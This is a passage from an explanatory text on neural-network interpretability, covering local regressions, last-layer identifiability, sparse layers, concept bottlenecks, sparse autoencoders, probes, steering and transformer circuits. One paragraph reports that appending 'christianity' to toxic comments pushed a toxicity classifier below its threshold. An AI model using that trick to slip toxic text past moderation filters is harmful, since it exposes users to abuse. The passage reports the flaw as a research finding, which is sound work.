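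However, the coefficients do not show how the foundation model chose the neighbours. Suppose living in a city raises the risk of default by 20 percentage points for young borrowers and lowers it by 20 points for old ones. If all four combinations of age and location are equally common, the shared regression gives city a coefficient of zero. If a young city borrower's neighbours are all young and live in cities, the local regression also gives zero, because city does not vary among them. Yet the same borrower in the countryside would have different neighbours and a predicted risk 20 points lower. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a zero coefficient does not mean that the prediction is independent of the input.

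Their experiments suggest that the choice of neighbours matters a great deal. On ten datasets, the shared regression alone was 76.1% accurate, and adding the local correction raised this to 89.9%. A version with only the local regression reached 90.2%, but in 32% of cases it gave every input a contribution of zero. In those cases the prediction was a weighted average over the neighbours, so explaining it would mean explaining why the foundation model treated them as similar.

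Eisenberg and colleagues also tested whether the largest coefficients identify the relevant inputs, using four simulated tasks where those inputs differ between cases. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a method selects exactly the relevant inputs. TICL³ averaged 0.54, compared with 0.49 for MAPLE, an earlier method that finds neighbours with a random forest. LIME, applied afterwards to the foundation model, averaged 0.71. They do not treat LIME as a direct competitor because its scores play no part in the predictions. But for an analyst who wants to know which inputs matter in the data, LIME worked better on these tasks.

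## The last layer as a regression on learned features

Networks that output coefficients can give each case its own set. An ordinary classifier has one set for all cases in its last layer, and these coefficients multiply learned features instead of inputs.

If the last hidden layer has M features, h₁ to h_M, the network gives each class k a score

scoreₖ = bₖ + wₖ₁h₁ + … + wₖ_Mh_M = bₖ + wₖ·h

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This is multinomial logistic regression, so its coefficients have their exact meaning. If the seventh feature has a coefficient of 0.9 for "fox" and 0.2 for "dog", one more unit of it multiplies the odds of a fox against a dog by exp(0.7) = 2.01. The difficulty is to find out what the seventh feature is.

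### Interchangeable features

Different features can give the same predictions with different coefficients. For any matrix A that has an inverse,

w·h = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah)

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Written out, the right side is wᵀA⁻¹Ah, and A⁻¹A cancels.

Suppose a network's score is 3h₁ + h₂. A second network that computes h₁ + h₂ in place of h₁ gives the same score with coefficients of 3 and −2, because 3(h₁ + h₂) − 2h₂ = 3h₁ + h₂. The feature h₂ is identical in both networks, but its coefficient is 1 in the first and −2 in the second. Both coefficients are correct, because the first gives the effect of raising h₂ with h₁ held fixed, and the second gives the effect with h₁ + h₂ held fixed.

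*Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) points out that the features of any layer can be mixed by an invertible linear map without changing the predictions, because the next layer's weights can undo the mixing. A ReLU network of a given size cannot produce every such mixture exactly, but a larger one can, and the two networks make the same predictions.

### How far the predictions determine the features

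Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under one condition these linear mixtures are the only ambiguity. Suppose two networks with M features each, h and h*, give the same probabilities for every input. The proof has three steps:

1. For any two classes a and b, the softmax denominator cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. Leaving out the intercepts, which one can treat as coefficients of a constant feature, the logarithm of this ratio is (wₐ − w_b)·h. It must therefore equal (w*ₐ − w*_b)·h*.
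2. Collecting M pairs of classes gives M such equations, or Lᵀh = L*ᵀh*, where the columns of L and L* are the differences between coefficient vectors.
3. If these differences are linearly independent, L and L* have inverses. Then h = L⁻ᵀL*ᵀh*, an invertible linear transformation of h*.

The linear independence condition requires at least M + 1 classes. Language models usually satisfy it because they have fewer features than the tens of thousands of words or word fragments they choose from when predicting the next one. A standard ImageNet classifier with 2,048 features does not satisfy it, because ImageNet is a collection of photographs in only 1,000 categories.

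*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the condition and also compares networks with different numbers of features. When two such networks make the same predictions, only the part of their features that affects the predictions is guaranteed to match up to a linear transformation. In a yes-or-no classifier, this part is a single number, the log-odds. If the log-odds are h₁ + h₂, adding any function of the inputs to h₁ and subtracting it from h₂ leaves the predictions unchanged.

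Both theorems assume exactly equal predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that nearly equal predictions are not enough. A simplified version of their construction has four classes and two features. All cases of a class lie at one compass point, at distance 1 from the centre, and the class's coefficient vector points in the same direction with length 10. For each case, the correct class has a score of 10, its two neighbours 0 and the opposite class −10, so the correct class has a probability of 0.9999. Swapping the positions of the east and south classes, along with their coefficients, changes no probability by more than 0.00005. But no linear transformation can produce the new layout, because linear transformations keep opposite points opposite, and the north and south classes are no longer opposite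 each other.

Nielsen and colleagues also found clearly dissimilar features in some image classifiers that performed about equally well. In their simulations, wider networks had more similar features. Roeder and colleagues report that features came closer to a linear match with more data and larger networks.

Even a perfect linear match would not be enough to name individual features. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger et al., 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a classifier recovers the true factors behind the data up to a linear transformation. If the true factors behind some pictures are size and brightness, one network might have the features "size plus brightness" and "size minus brightness". Both factors can be recovered as weighted sums of these features, but neither feature represents size alone.

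Stronger assumptions can remove this ambiguity. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that each unit represents exactly one factor if the factors are non-negative with exponential distributions, the units cannot be negative, there are as many units as factors, and training favours small activations. For example, suppose two independent factors each have a mean and a standard deviation of 1. A unit that represents one factor has an average squared activation of 1² + 1² = 2. An equal mixture of both, scaled to the same standard deviation, has a mean of √2 and an average squared activation of 3, so training favours the unit that represents one factor. A unit cannot represent the difference between the factors because that difference would sometimes be negative.

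In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, units matched single factors only when both the factors and the units were non-negative. For a real classifier, researchers usually don't know how many factors there are or how they are distributed, so they have tried other ways to make the features readable.

### Sparse final layers

An ImageNet classifier with 2,048 features has over two million coefficients in its last layer. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the features of a trained network and refit only this layer, with a penalty on the coefficients:

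penalty = λ[(1 − α)‖β‖²/2 + α Σ|βⱼ|]

The absolute values in the second term push many coefficients to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero coefficients, so the analyst can choose how much accuracy to give up for a sparser layer. On ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate layer.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The last two columns use only the features with the largest coefficients, ten for images and five for text. For the text tasks, random guessing gives about 50%.

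| Task | Ordinary layer | Sparse layer | Ordinary, largest only | Sparse, largest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 | 69.8 |
| Ten kinds of scene | 83.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 77.4 |
| Positive or negative sentences | 91.5 | 90.4 | 53.1 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 82.3 |
| Obscene comments | 80.4 | 77.3 | 50.0 | 72.4 |
| Insulting comments | 72.7 | 77.1 | 50.0 | 75.8 |

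Sparsity lowered accuracy by between 1 and 6 percentage points on five tasks and raised it on insults. Looking only at the largest coefficients of an ordinary layer can be misleading. On sentences, the ordinary layer's top five features predicted barely better than chance, while all the others together still reached 91.3% accuracy.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the classifier's output. They showed annotators five features of an unnamed class with their coefficients, then asked which of three photographs the model considered most likely to belong to that class. People chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

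The sparse layer also exposed a fault in a model for detecting toxic comments. Its developers had retrained it so that it would not associate words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities with toxicity. In the sparse version, such words were prominent in features that lowered the toxicity score. Wong and colleagues therefore added "christianity" to the end of comments that the model had correctly classified as toxic. In their examples, the score fell below the threshold for toxicity, in one case from 0.51 to 0.45.

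People have to name the features themselves, based on the words or image regions that LIME highlights and on artificial pictures that activate each feature strongly. These pictures are often hard to interpret for standard image classifiers, so the paper mainly shows pictures from networks trained to resist small manipulations of the image.

Sparsity also depends on which features the network has learned. The score 3h₁ has one term, but with the features h₁ + h₂ and h₂, the same score is 3(h₁ + h₂) − 3h₂, which has two.

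### Concept bottlenecks

Another option is to decide what the features should mean before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train each unit in one layer to predict a different named concept. The layers after it take only these units' outputs as input. In their bird classifier, the concepts are 112 attributes such as wing colour, and a multinomial logistic regression predicts one of 200 species from them. Each coefficient therefore belongs to a named attribute. Their model for grading arthritis in knee x-rays has ten concepts, such as bone spurs, but a small network follows them, so it has no single coefficient per concept.

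Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the model. Independent training fits the final part on the true concepts, sequential training fits it on the predicted concepts, and joint training trains the whole model at once.

| Model | X-ray grade (RMSE) | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
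| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, but reduced it by between 2 and 7 percentage points on birds. Koh and colleagues got the 9.3% for the standard network by fitting linear classifiers to its hidden units after training, so a network trained only on species represents the attributes less clearly.

A user can also correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that value and get a new grade. Such corrections considerably improved accuracy in simulations. They show how the model's prediction depends on the concept, but not how removing a bone spur would affect the patient's arthritis.

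The names come from human annotators, who are radiologists for the x-rays. The bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species had. A network could therefore learn to recognise the species and infer a wing colour that is not visible in the picture.

### How concepts leak

Even an accurate concept unit can carry information that its name does not suggest. The regression usually receives a probability or log-odds for each concept instead of a yes or no. Suppose a network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd, and one of its concepts is "this is a 4". It might assign that concept a probability of 0.02 for a 9, because a 9 resembles a 4, and 0.001 for a 0. Both round to "no", but their log-odds are −3.9 and −6.9, so the regression can use the difference to distinguish the odd 9 from the even 0. The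 coefficient of "this is a 4" then partly measures resemblance to a 9.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that such leakage occurs even with concepts unrelated to the task, and grows with the number of random concepts. Training the concepts before the task, adding unnamed units for the remaining information, and removing correlations between concepts all failed to fully prevent it. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 removes the information in the probabilities, but can make the classifier less accurate if it relied on that information.

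*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts. Task leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries more information about the response than the true concept does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) detects it by ranking the concepts by their true correlation with the response and fitting linear classifiers to the least correlated ones, which should predict the response poorly. The predicted concepts leak if classifiers fitted to them do better than classifiers fitted to the true concepts.

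A low leakage score does not prove that the concepts work as intended. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the average extra information about the response in four types of concept model, with one training run each. The score was 0.052 for the original bottleneck, about 0.1 for two variants and only 0.002 for a model called ECBM. But ECBM predicts the response from the image rather than from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would do little to improve its predictions.

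Another problem, besides leakage, is that a unit can predict "wing colour" accurately without using the wing. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc explanations to look for the parts of an image behind each concept, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

Many newer bottlenecks need no annotated concepts. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), most rely on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. This saves a great deal of annotation, but the accuracy of a unit's name depends on how well CLIP matches the phrase to the picture, and no expert has checked each match.

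### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for readable features after training. It turns the M features of a layer into a larger number of new ones, z, most of which are zero for any given case, and reconstructs the original features from them:

z = ReLU(Mh + b) and ĥ = Mᵀz

Here the matrix M has one row for each new feature. *XNNTab* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) uses this form for tabular data. Its training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps z sparse.

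XNNTab first trains an ordinary network, then an autoencoder on its last hidden layer. Next, it adjusts the coefficients W of the final layer so that they work with the reconstructed features. Finally, it combines two linear steps into one. The scores are Wĥ = WMᵀz, so the new features have the coefficients

W′ = WMᵀ

If the original coefficients are 3 and 1, and the row of M for a new feature is (0.6, 0.8), that feature's coefficient is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

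The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | XNNTab | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High incomes | 0.782 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Departing customers | 0.601 | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
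| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.632 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Cars | 0.358 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

XNNTab lost practically no accuracy compared with the ordinary network. Only on credit risk did logistic regression do equally well.

To name a feature, a program collects the cases that activate it most and searches for a simple rule that selects only such cases. One feature in the income data has the rule "capital gain above 34,569", which covers 73% of the collected cases. Another has the rule "female, at most 18 years old and working at most 24 hours a week", which covers 24%. Some features have no rule but still contribute to predictions. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, an earlier version of the work, calls the model fully interpretable, but the later paper acknowledges that the rules are post-hoc and incomplete.

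The coefficients can be hard to use even when the rules are good. Seven of the 15 income features the paper lists describe a capital gain above some threshold between 14,682 and 34,569. A person with a gain of 40,000 probably activates several of them, so the effect of a large gain is spread over their coefficients. The number of active features per prediction also varies, from about 3 for spam to 115 for forest cover.

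### Do autoencoders find the same features twice?

If an autoencoder discovered the features that a network uses, training it again from different random starting weights should give the same result. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of its weights was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

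Only 30% of the 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B were shared between autoencoders, compared with 42% of the roughly 33,000 from the much smaller Pythia 160M. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Autoencoders that use ReLU and a penalty on absolute values agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

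A feature found by only one autoencoder can still seem meaningful. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model wrote this description, which scored 0.87 out of 1 when used to predict where the feature was active. So a good description doesn't show that another autoencoder would find the same feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found more agreement between autoencoders in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, though most features reappeared in almost all of them or almost none. The difference between 75% and 30% may partly reflect size, because Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger autoencoders.

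Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction or the language model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Together, however, they covered much the same subspace in every run, although their individual directions differed. This is the same ambiguity as that of the matrix A, but within part of the layer. An analyst can train several autoencoders and interpret only the features that reappear.

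### Linear probes

A linear probe is a logistic regression fitted to the hidden units of a trained network, usually to find out whether those units represent some concept. Probing leaves the network unchanged, so it does not reduce its accuracy. The name of the concept comes from the labels in the probe's training data.

A probe that predicts a concept well on new cases shows that a weighted sum of the hidden units contains information about the concept, but not that the network uses this information. Suppose h₂ records the colour of the background, and the classifier's score is 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe can recover the colour perfectly from h₂, even though h₂ has no effect on the score.

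Interpreting probe accuracy also requires a suitable baseline. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B to predict how it would resolve conflicting instructions. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where chance is 0.50. But a classifier given only the type of constraint and a few other facts about the instructions reached 0.80, so the hidden units added 17 percentage points over that baseline.

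People also often use a probe's coefficients for steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden units to change what the model does. An alternative direction is the difference between the class means, Δμ, which is the average of the hidden units when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent. The two directions differ for the same reason that weights differ from activation patterns. If both classes have the covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ.

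Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare a whole range of directions between these two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

With λ = 0 this is the best probe, and with a very large λ it is the difference in means. Consider the earlier pair of sensors, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s and d have variances of 1 and 4 within each class, and suppose only the mean of s differs between the classes, by 1. Then Δμ = (1, 0), and the formula gives:

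| λ | Direction |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) |
| 4.5 | (1, −0.47) |
| 45 | (1, −0.08) |
| very large | (1, 0) |

Subtracting x₂ helps detect s, but imitating an increase in s means raising x₁ and leaving x₂ unchanged, because s has no effect on x₂.

Sadeghi and Becker tested both uses on three language models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) with two concepts, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review. They estimated Σ from fewer examples than the layer has dimensions, so the estimate had no inverse and λ could not be zero. To make steering comparable, they scaled every direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

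The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The difference in means was better for steering towards true answers, where the best probe had only 21% to 64% of its effect. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them did 27% to 56% better. This advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when probing and steering used the same kind of text. Across ten layers of each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

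These probes are calculated from the formula rather than by fitting a logistic regression. The two methods agree in large samples if the classes are normally distributed with equal covariances, but they can differ when there are more hidden units than cases.

Multiplying the features by a matrix A also affects the two directions differently. A probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, like any other set of coefficients, whereas the difference in means becomes AΔμ, like the features. Sadeghi and Becker used the corresponding rules to transfer directions between models, with linear maps fitted to neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. Transferred differences in means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 comparisons they kept less than the probes. Part of this loss may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truth and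 sentiment considerably worse than the neutral ones.

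## Reading the weights of transformers

Probes and sparse autoencoders describe a language model's hidden units, but not how the weights produce them. Nobody can read all the weights of a large transformer, but *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that the smallest transformers reduce to tables of coefficients. It starts with a transformer that has no layers and adds layers one at a time.

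A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It turns every token into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Each layer then computes new numbers and adds them to this list, so the list at each position is a running total, known as the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are small feedforward networks that act on each position separately. Finally, an unembedding table turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

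### No layers

Without layers, the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Let t be a list of dummy variables, with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other. Then

scores = W_U W_E t

where W_E contains the embeddings and W_U is the unembedding table. This is a multinomial logistic regression of the next token on the current one, and the product W_U W_E is its table of coefficients. If the entries for "Barack" are 9 for "Obama" and 4 for "said", then "Obama" is exp(5) = 148 times as likely as "said" to come after "Barack". The best table approximates the logarithms of how often each token follows each other token.

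With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so a reader can look up single entries but can't take in the whole table. The entries also depend on each other, because with a width of 768, W_U and W_E have only 76.8 million parameters between them and the table has a rank of at most 768. This makes the model a reduced-rank regression.

As in any softmax regression, the table is identifiable up to a constant for each current token, but the embeddings are unidentifiable for the same reason as a classifier's learned features.

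The limited rank can produce coefficients that correspond to nothing in the data. Suppose there are five tokens, each with its own unique successor, and the width is 2. The model can place the five embeddings at equal angles around a circle and give each successor's unembedding the same direction as its token's embedding. If all these vectors have length 1, the correct successor has a score of 1, the successors of the two neighbouring tokens have 0.31, and the other two have −0.81. Multiplying all scores by 20 gives the correct successor a probability of 0.999998. But for each token, the table now has entries of 6.2 for two of the tokens that never follow it and −16.2 for the other two. This difference comes only from fitting five tokens into two dimensions.

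### One attention layer

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position i, each head compares the current token with every token up to that point, turns the comparisons into attention weights, and adds a weighted sum to the residual stream:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ are positive and sum to 1, and researchers say a head attends to a token if the token's weight is large. The matrix W_QK combines the head's parameters for choosing tokens, and W_OV combines its parameters for copying information from them.

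In a model with one attention layer and no MLP, xⱼ is just the embedding W_E tⱼ. Substituting this into the formulas, and applying the unembedding to the result, gives

sᵢⱼ = tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) tⱼ

scores at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ over heads of Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_U W_OV W_E) tⱼ

Each head therefore has two tables indexed by pairs of tokens. The QK table, in the brackets of the first formula, determines which tokens the head attends to. The OV table, in the brackets of the second formula, gives the amount an attended token adds to the score of each possible next token.

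Suppose the text so far is "keep it in". For the current token "in", let the QK entries be 2 for "keep" and 0 for "it" and "in". The attention weights are then 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. If the OV entry from "keep" to "mind" is 3 and the entries from the other two words are 0, the head adds 0.787 × 3 = 2.36 to the score of "mind". The odds of "mind" against a token that the head doesn't affect then increase by a factor of 10.6.

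The two tables cannot represent every interaction between three tokens. If a head helps to predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it needs positive OV entries from "keep" to both "mind" and "bay". It must then also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the tables. They also found that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's score.

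This interpretation is exact for such a model, apart from biases and normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues left out for simplicity. But it has the usual difficulties of a regression with correlated inputs. For example, a head may have an entry of zero because another head already has the same effect. They conclude that they understand the one-layer model the way one understands a giant linear regression.

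### Large coefficients without a function

Interference like that in the five-token example also occurs in trained models. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a width of 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and an MLP. They approximated the MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate it using features that are mostly zero. Multiplying out all the tables turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million coefficients between tokens, positions, features and scores.

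In the table that links the current token directly to the next one, the largest coefficient for "IN" belongs to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this coefficient can only make predictions worse. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it. Someone who read the coefficients for "IN" from largest to smallest would therefore start with one that has no function.

Turner and colleagues therefore ranked coefficients by how much they change the output probabilities. For "IN", this ranking moved "utions" far down the list and brought up plausible upper-case endings such as "T" and "E". Removing the 70% of coefficients with the smallest effects raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3.

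That still leaves about 100 million coefficients. In a random sample, 47.6% improved the predictions on average, many only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the coefficients account for 90% of the total benefit, but that is still 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

### Two layers and induction heads

In a model with two attention layers, the second layer's heads receive the output of the first layer's heads, so the residual stream at a position no longer depends only on the token there. The best-known result of this composition is the induction head, which continues sequences that appeared earlier in the input.

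Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" has just appeared for a second time:

1. At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies information about it. The residual stream at "urs" therefore records that "D" came before.
2. At the second "D", a head in the second layer compares the current token with these records. It finds a match at "urs" and attends to that position.
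3. This head's OV table copies the attended token, which raises the score of "urs".

In an induction head, the attention score between "D" and "urs" depends on which token came before "urs", so it is not an entry in any table of token pairs. A head in a one-layer model scores each earlier token separately. Without information about position, such a model must make the same prediction after "A B C D A" as after "A D C B A", because the same tokens precede the same current token. An induction head predicts B after the first sequence and D after the second.

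Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on random token sequences, each repeated three times. The model could not rely on stored statistics about which tokens usually follow each other, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

In principle, one can still write the scores as a sum over paths through the model, with a table for each path, but the number of paths grows quickly. A model with two layers of 12 heads each has 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair, and the second layer's attention scores have further paths. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, paths through pairs of heads contributed little to the output directly, and composition mattered mainly because it changed where heads attended. They later found that a software error had made them underestimate the amount of composition in this model, although their account of induction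 heads still held.

Standard transformers also have MLP layers, which contain about two thirds of the model's parameters. The tables can't be multiplied through an MLP because its activation function is nonlinear.

### Attention weights as coefficients

Attention weights are much easier to obtain than these tables, because a model computes them for every text. When plotted, they resemble a list of coefficients, with one number per word. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights are not a valid explanation of a prediction. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), they studied recurrent networks, which process words one after another, with an added attention layer. They found that attention weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of word importance, and that very different attention weights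 could give nearly the same predictions.

For example, suppose a network classifies reviews by multiplying each word's attention weight by a value and adding the results. The values are 2 for "great", 2 for "excellent" and 0 for "the". Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total of 1.8, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The data cannot determine how to split the attention between the two adjectives, just as they cannot determine separate coefficients for two identical inputs.

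Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights independently of the parameters that compute them. A trained network uses the same parameters for every text, so it may be unable to produce the alternative weights for one text without changing its predictions for others. They also argued that an explanation does not have to be the only possible one.

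Later work supports parts of both positions. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that when Serrano and Smith removed words from texts to see how soon the prediction changed, attention weights combined with their gradients identified the important words better than attention weights alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed improvements to attention, but also cites Bastings and Filippova, who question the need for them when other methods measure a word's importance directly. Researchers still use attention weights, with some caution. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats them as partly transparent and checks how predictions change without the sentences that received the most attention.

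Much of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. An attention weight is the fraction of a token's value that enters a head's sum. It doesn't measure how much the prediction would change without that token, which is what people usually want from a coefficient. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 contributes 0.5. Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the size of the token's value, partly because many heads attend to an unimportant token when they have nothing to copy.

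Even these products can mislead when heads work together. In the "Dursley" example, the induction head's attention correctly shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "urs", but not that the earlier "D" was needed to find it.

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

An attention-only transformer becomes a linear function of its tokens if we record its attention weights for one text and treat them as constants. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) extends this to complete language models by also treating parts of the normalisation and activation functions as constants.

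The Swish activation is a simple example. It is defined as x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. If we freeze the sigmoid at 0.881, the function becomes 0.881x, which gives the same output at x = 2. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so freezing that measure makes this step linear too. The final output for a text with tokens 0 to k is then

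y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ is a table of coefficients specific to this text. Golden computed such tables for models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the models he compared, the sum matched the original output with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision.

Despite the paper's title, the formula is nearly exact only for the text it was computed from and does not hold for similar texts. For example, the Swish function frozen at x = 2 gives 2.64 at x = 3, where the correct value is 2.86. Extrapolating from x = 2 with the ordinary slope there, 1.091, gives 2.85. So unlike the local coefficients of a ReLU network, frozen coefficients do not give the effect of a small change in the input.

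The coefficients also depend on which parts one freezes. Llama models multiply a Swish function by another linear sum, as in Swish(x₁)·x₂. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 5.28. Golden freezes the Swish function, which gives x₂ a coefficient of 1.76 and x₁ a coefficient of 0. Freezing the sigmoid and x₂ instead gives x₁ a coefficient of 2.64 and x₂ a coefficient of 0. Both versions reproduce the output, but each attributes all of it to a different input.

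In a model with a width of 3,072, each table has 9.4 million entries, so Golden summarises it by its most important directions. A few directions account for most of each table. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", some of these directions correspond to input words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and others to possible next words such as "most". This gives a reasonable picture of what the model combines for one text, but it does not identify the steps between input and output.

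Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) aims to recover these steps. It replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to several later layers. According to *Paper of the Day*, a reader's summary, the method then freezes the attention weights and the normalisation for one text, which makes every link between features linear. This produces an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how much each contributed to other features and to the prediction. A graph covers a single text because the tables that apply to all texts contain too many interference weights.

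With attention and normalisation frozen, the contributions are exact for the replacement model, which only approximates the original MLPs. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, another set of reading notes, reports that the largest replacement model chose the same most likely token as the original on 50% of texts. Adding the difference back as an error term, as Turner and colleagues do in their one-layer model, makes the totals match but leaves that part of the output unexplained. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs partly reveal a model's steps.

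Freezing attention also removes the explanation of why a head attended to a particular token. In the "Dursley" example, such a graph can trace the prediction back to the earlier "urs" but cannot show that the match with "D" directed the attention there. Later work also computes contributions to the attention scores, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) notes that this usually doesn't produce simple circuits because the computation is spread across many heads.

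Transcoders may be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described with about as few active units using its own MLP neurons as using sparse autoencoders. Tracing circuits through the original neurons would avoid the error a transcoder introduces by approximating the MLP, but those neurons still need to be interpreted.

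### Layers with readable interactions

Instead of approximating an MLP, one can choose an activation that leaves its coefficients readable. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums for each unit and multiplies them:

h = (w·x)(v·x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢvⱼ xᵢxⱼ

Each unit is therefore a regression on products of inputs. One bilinear unit can compute exclusive-or. With w = v = (1, −1), its output is (x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂². Since the inputs are 0 or 1, squaring doesn't change them, and the output equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the regression with a product term from earlier. Doubling w and halving v changes the weights but not the coefficients on the products.

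A layer with 768 inputs has 295,296 such coefficients for each output. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, summarise them by eigendecomposition, which rewrites the sum of products as a sum of squares:

Σₘ λₘ(eₘ·x)²

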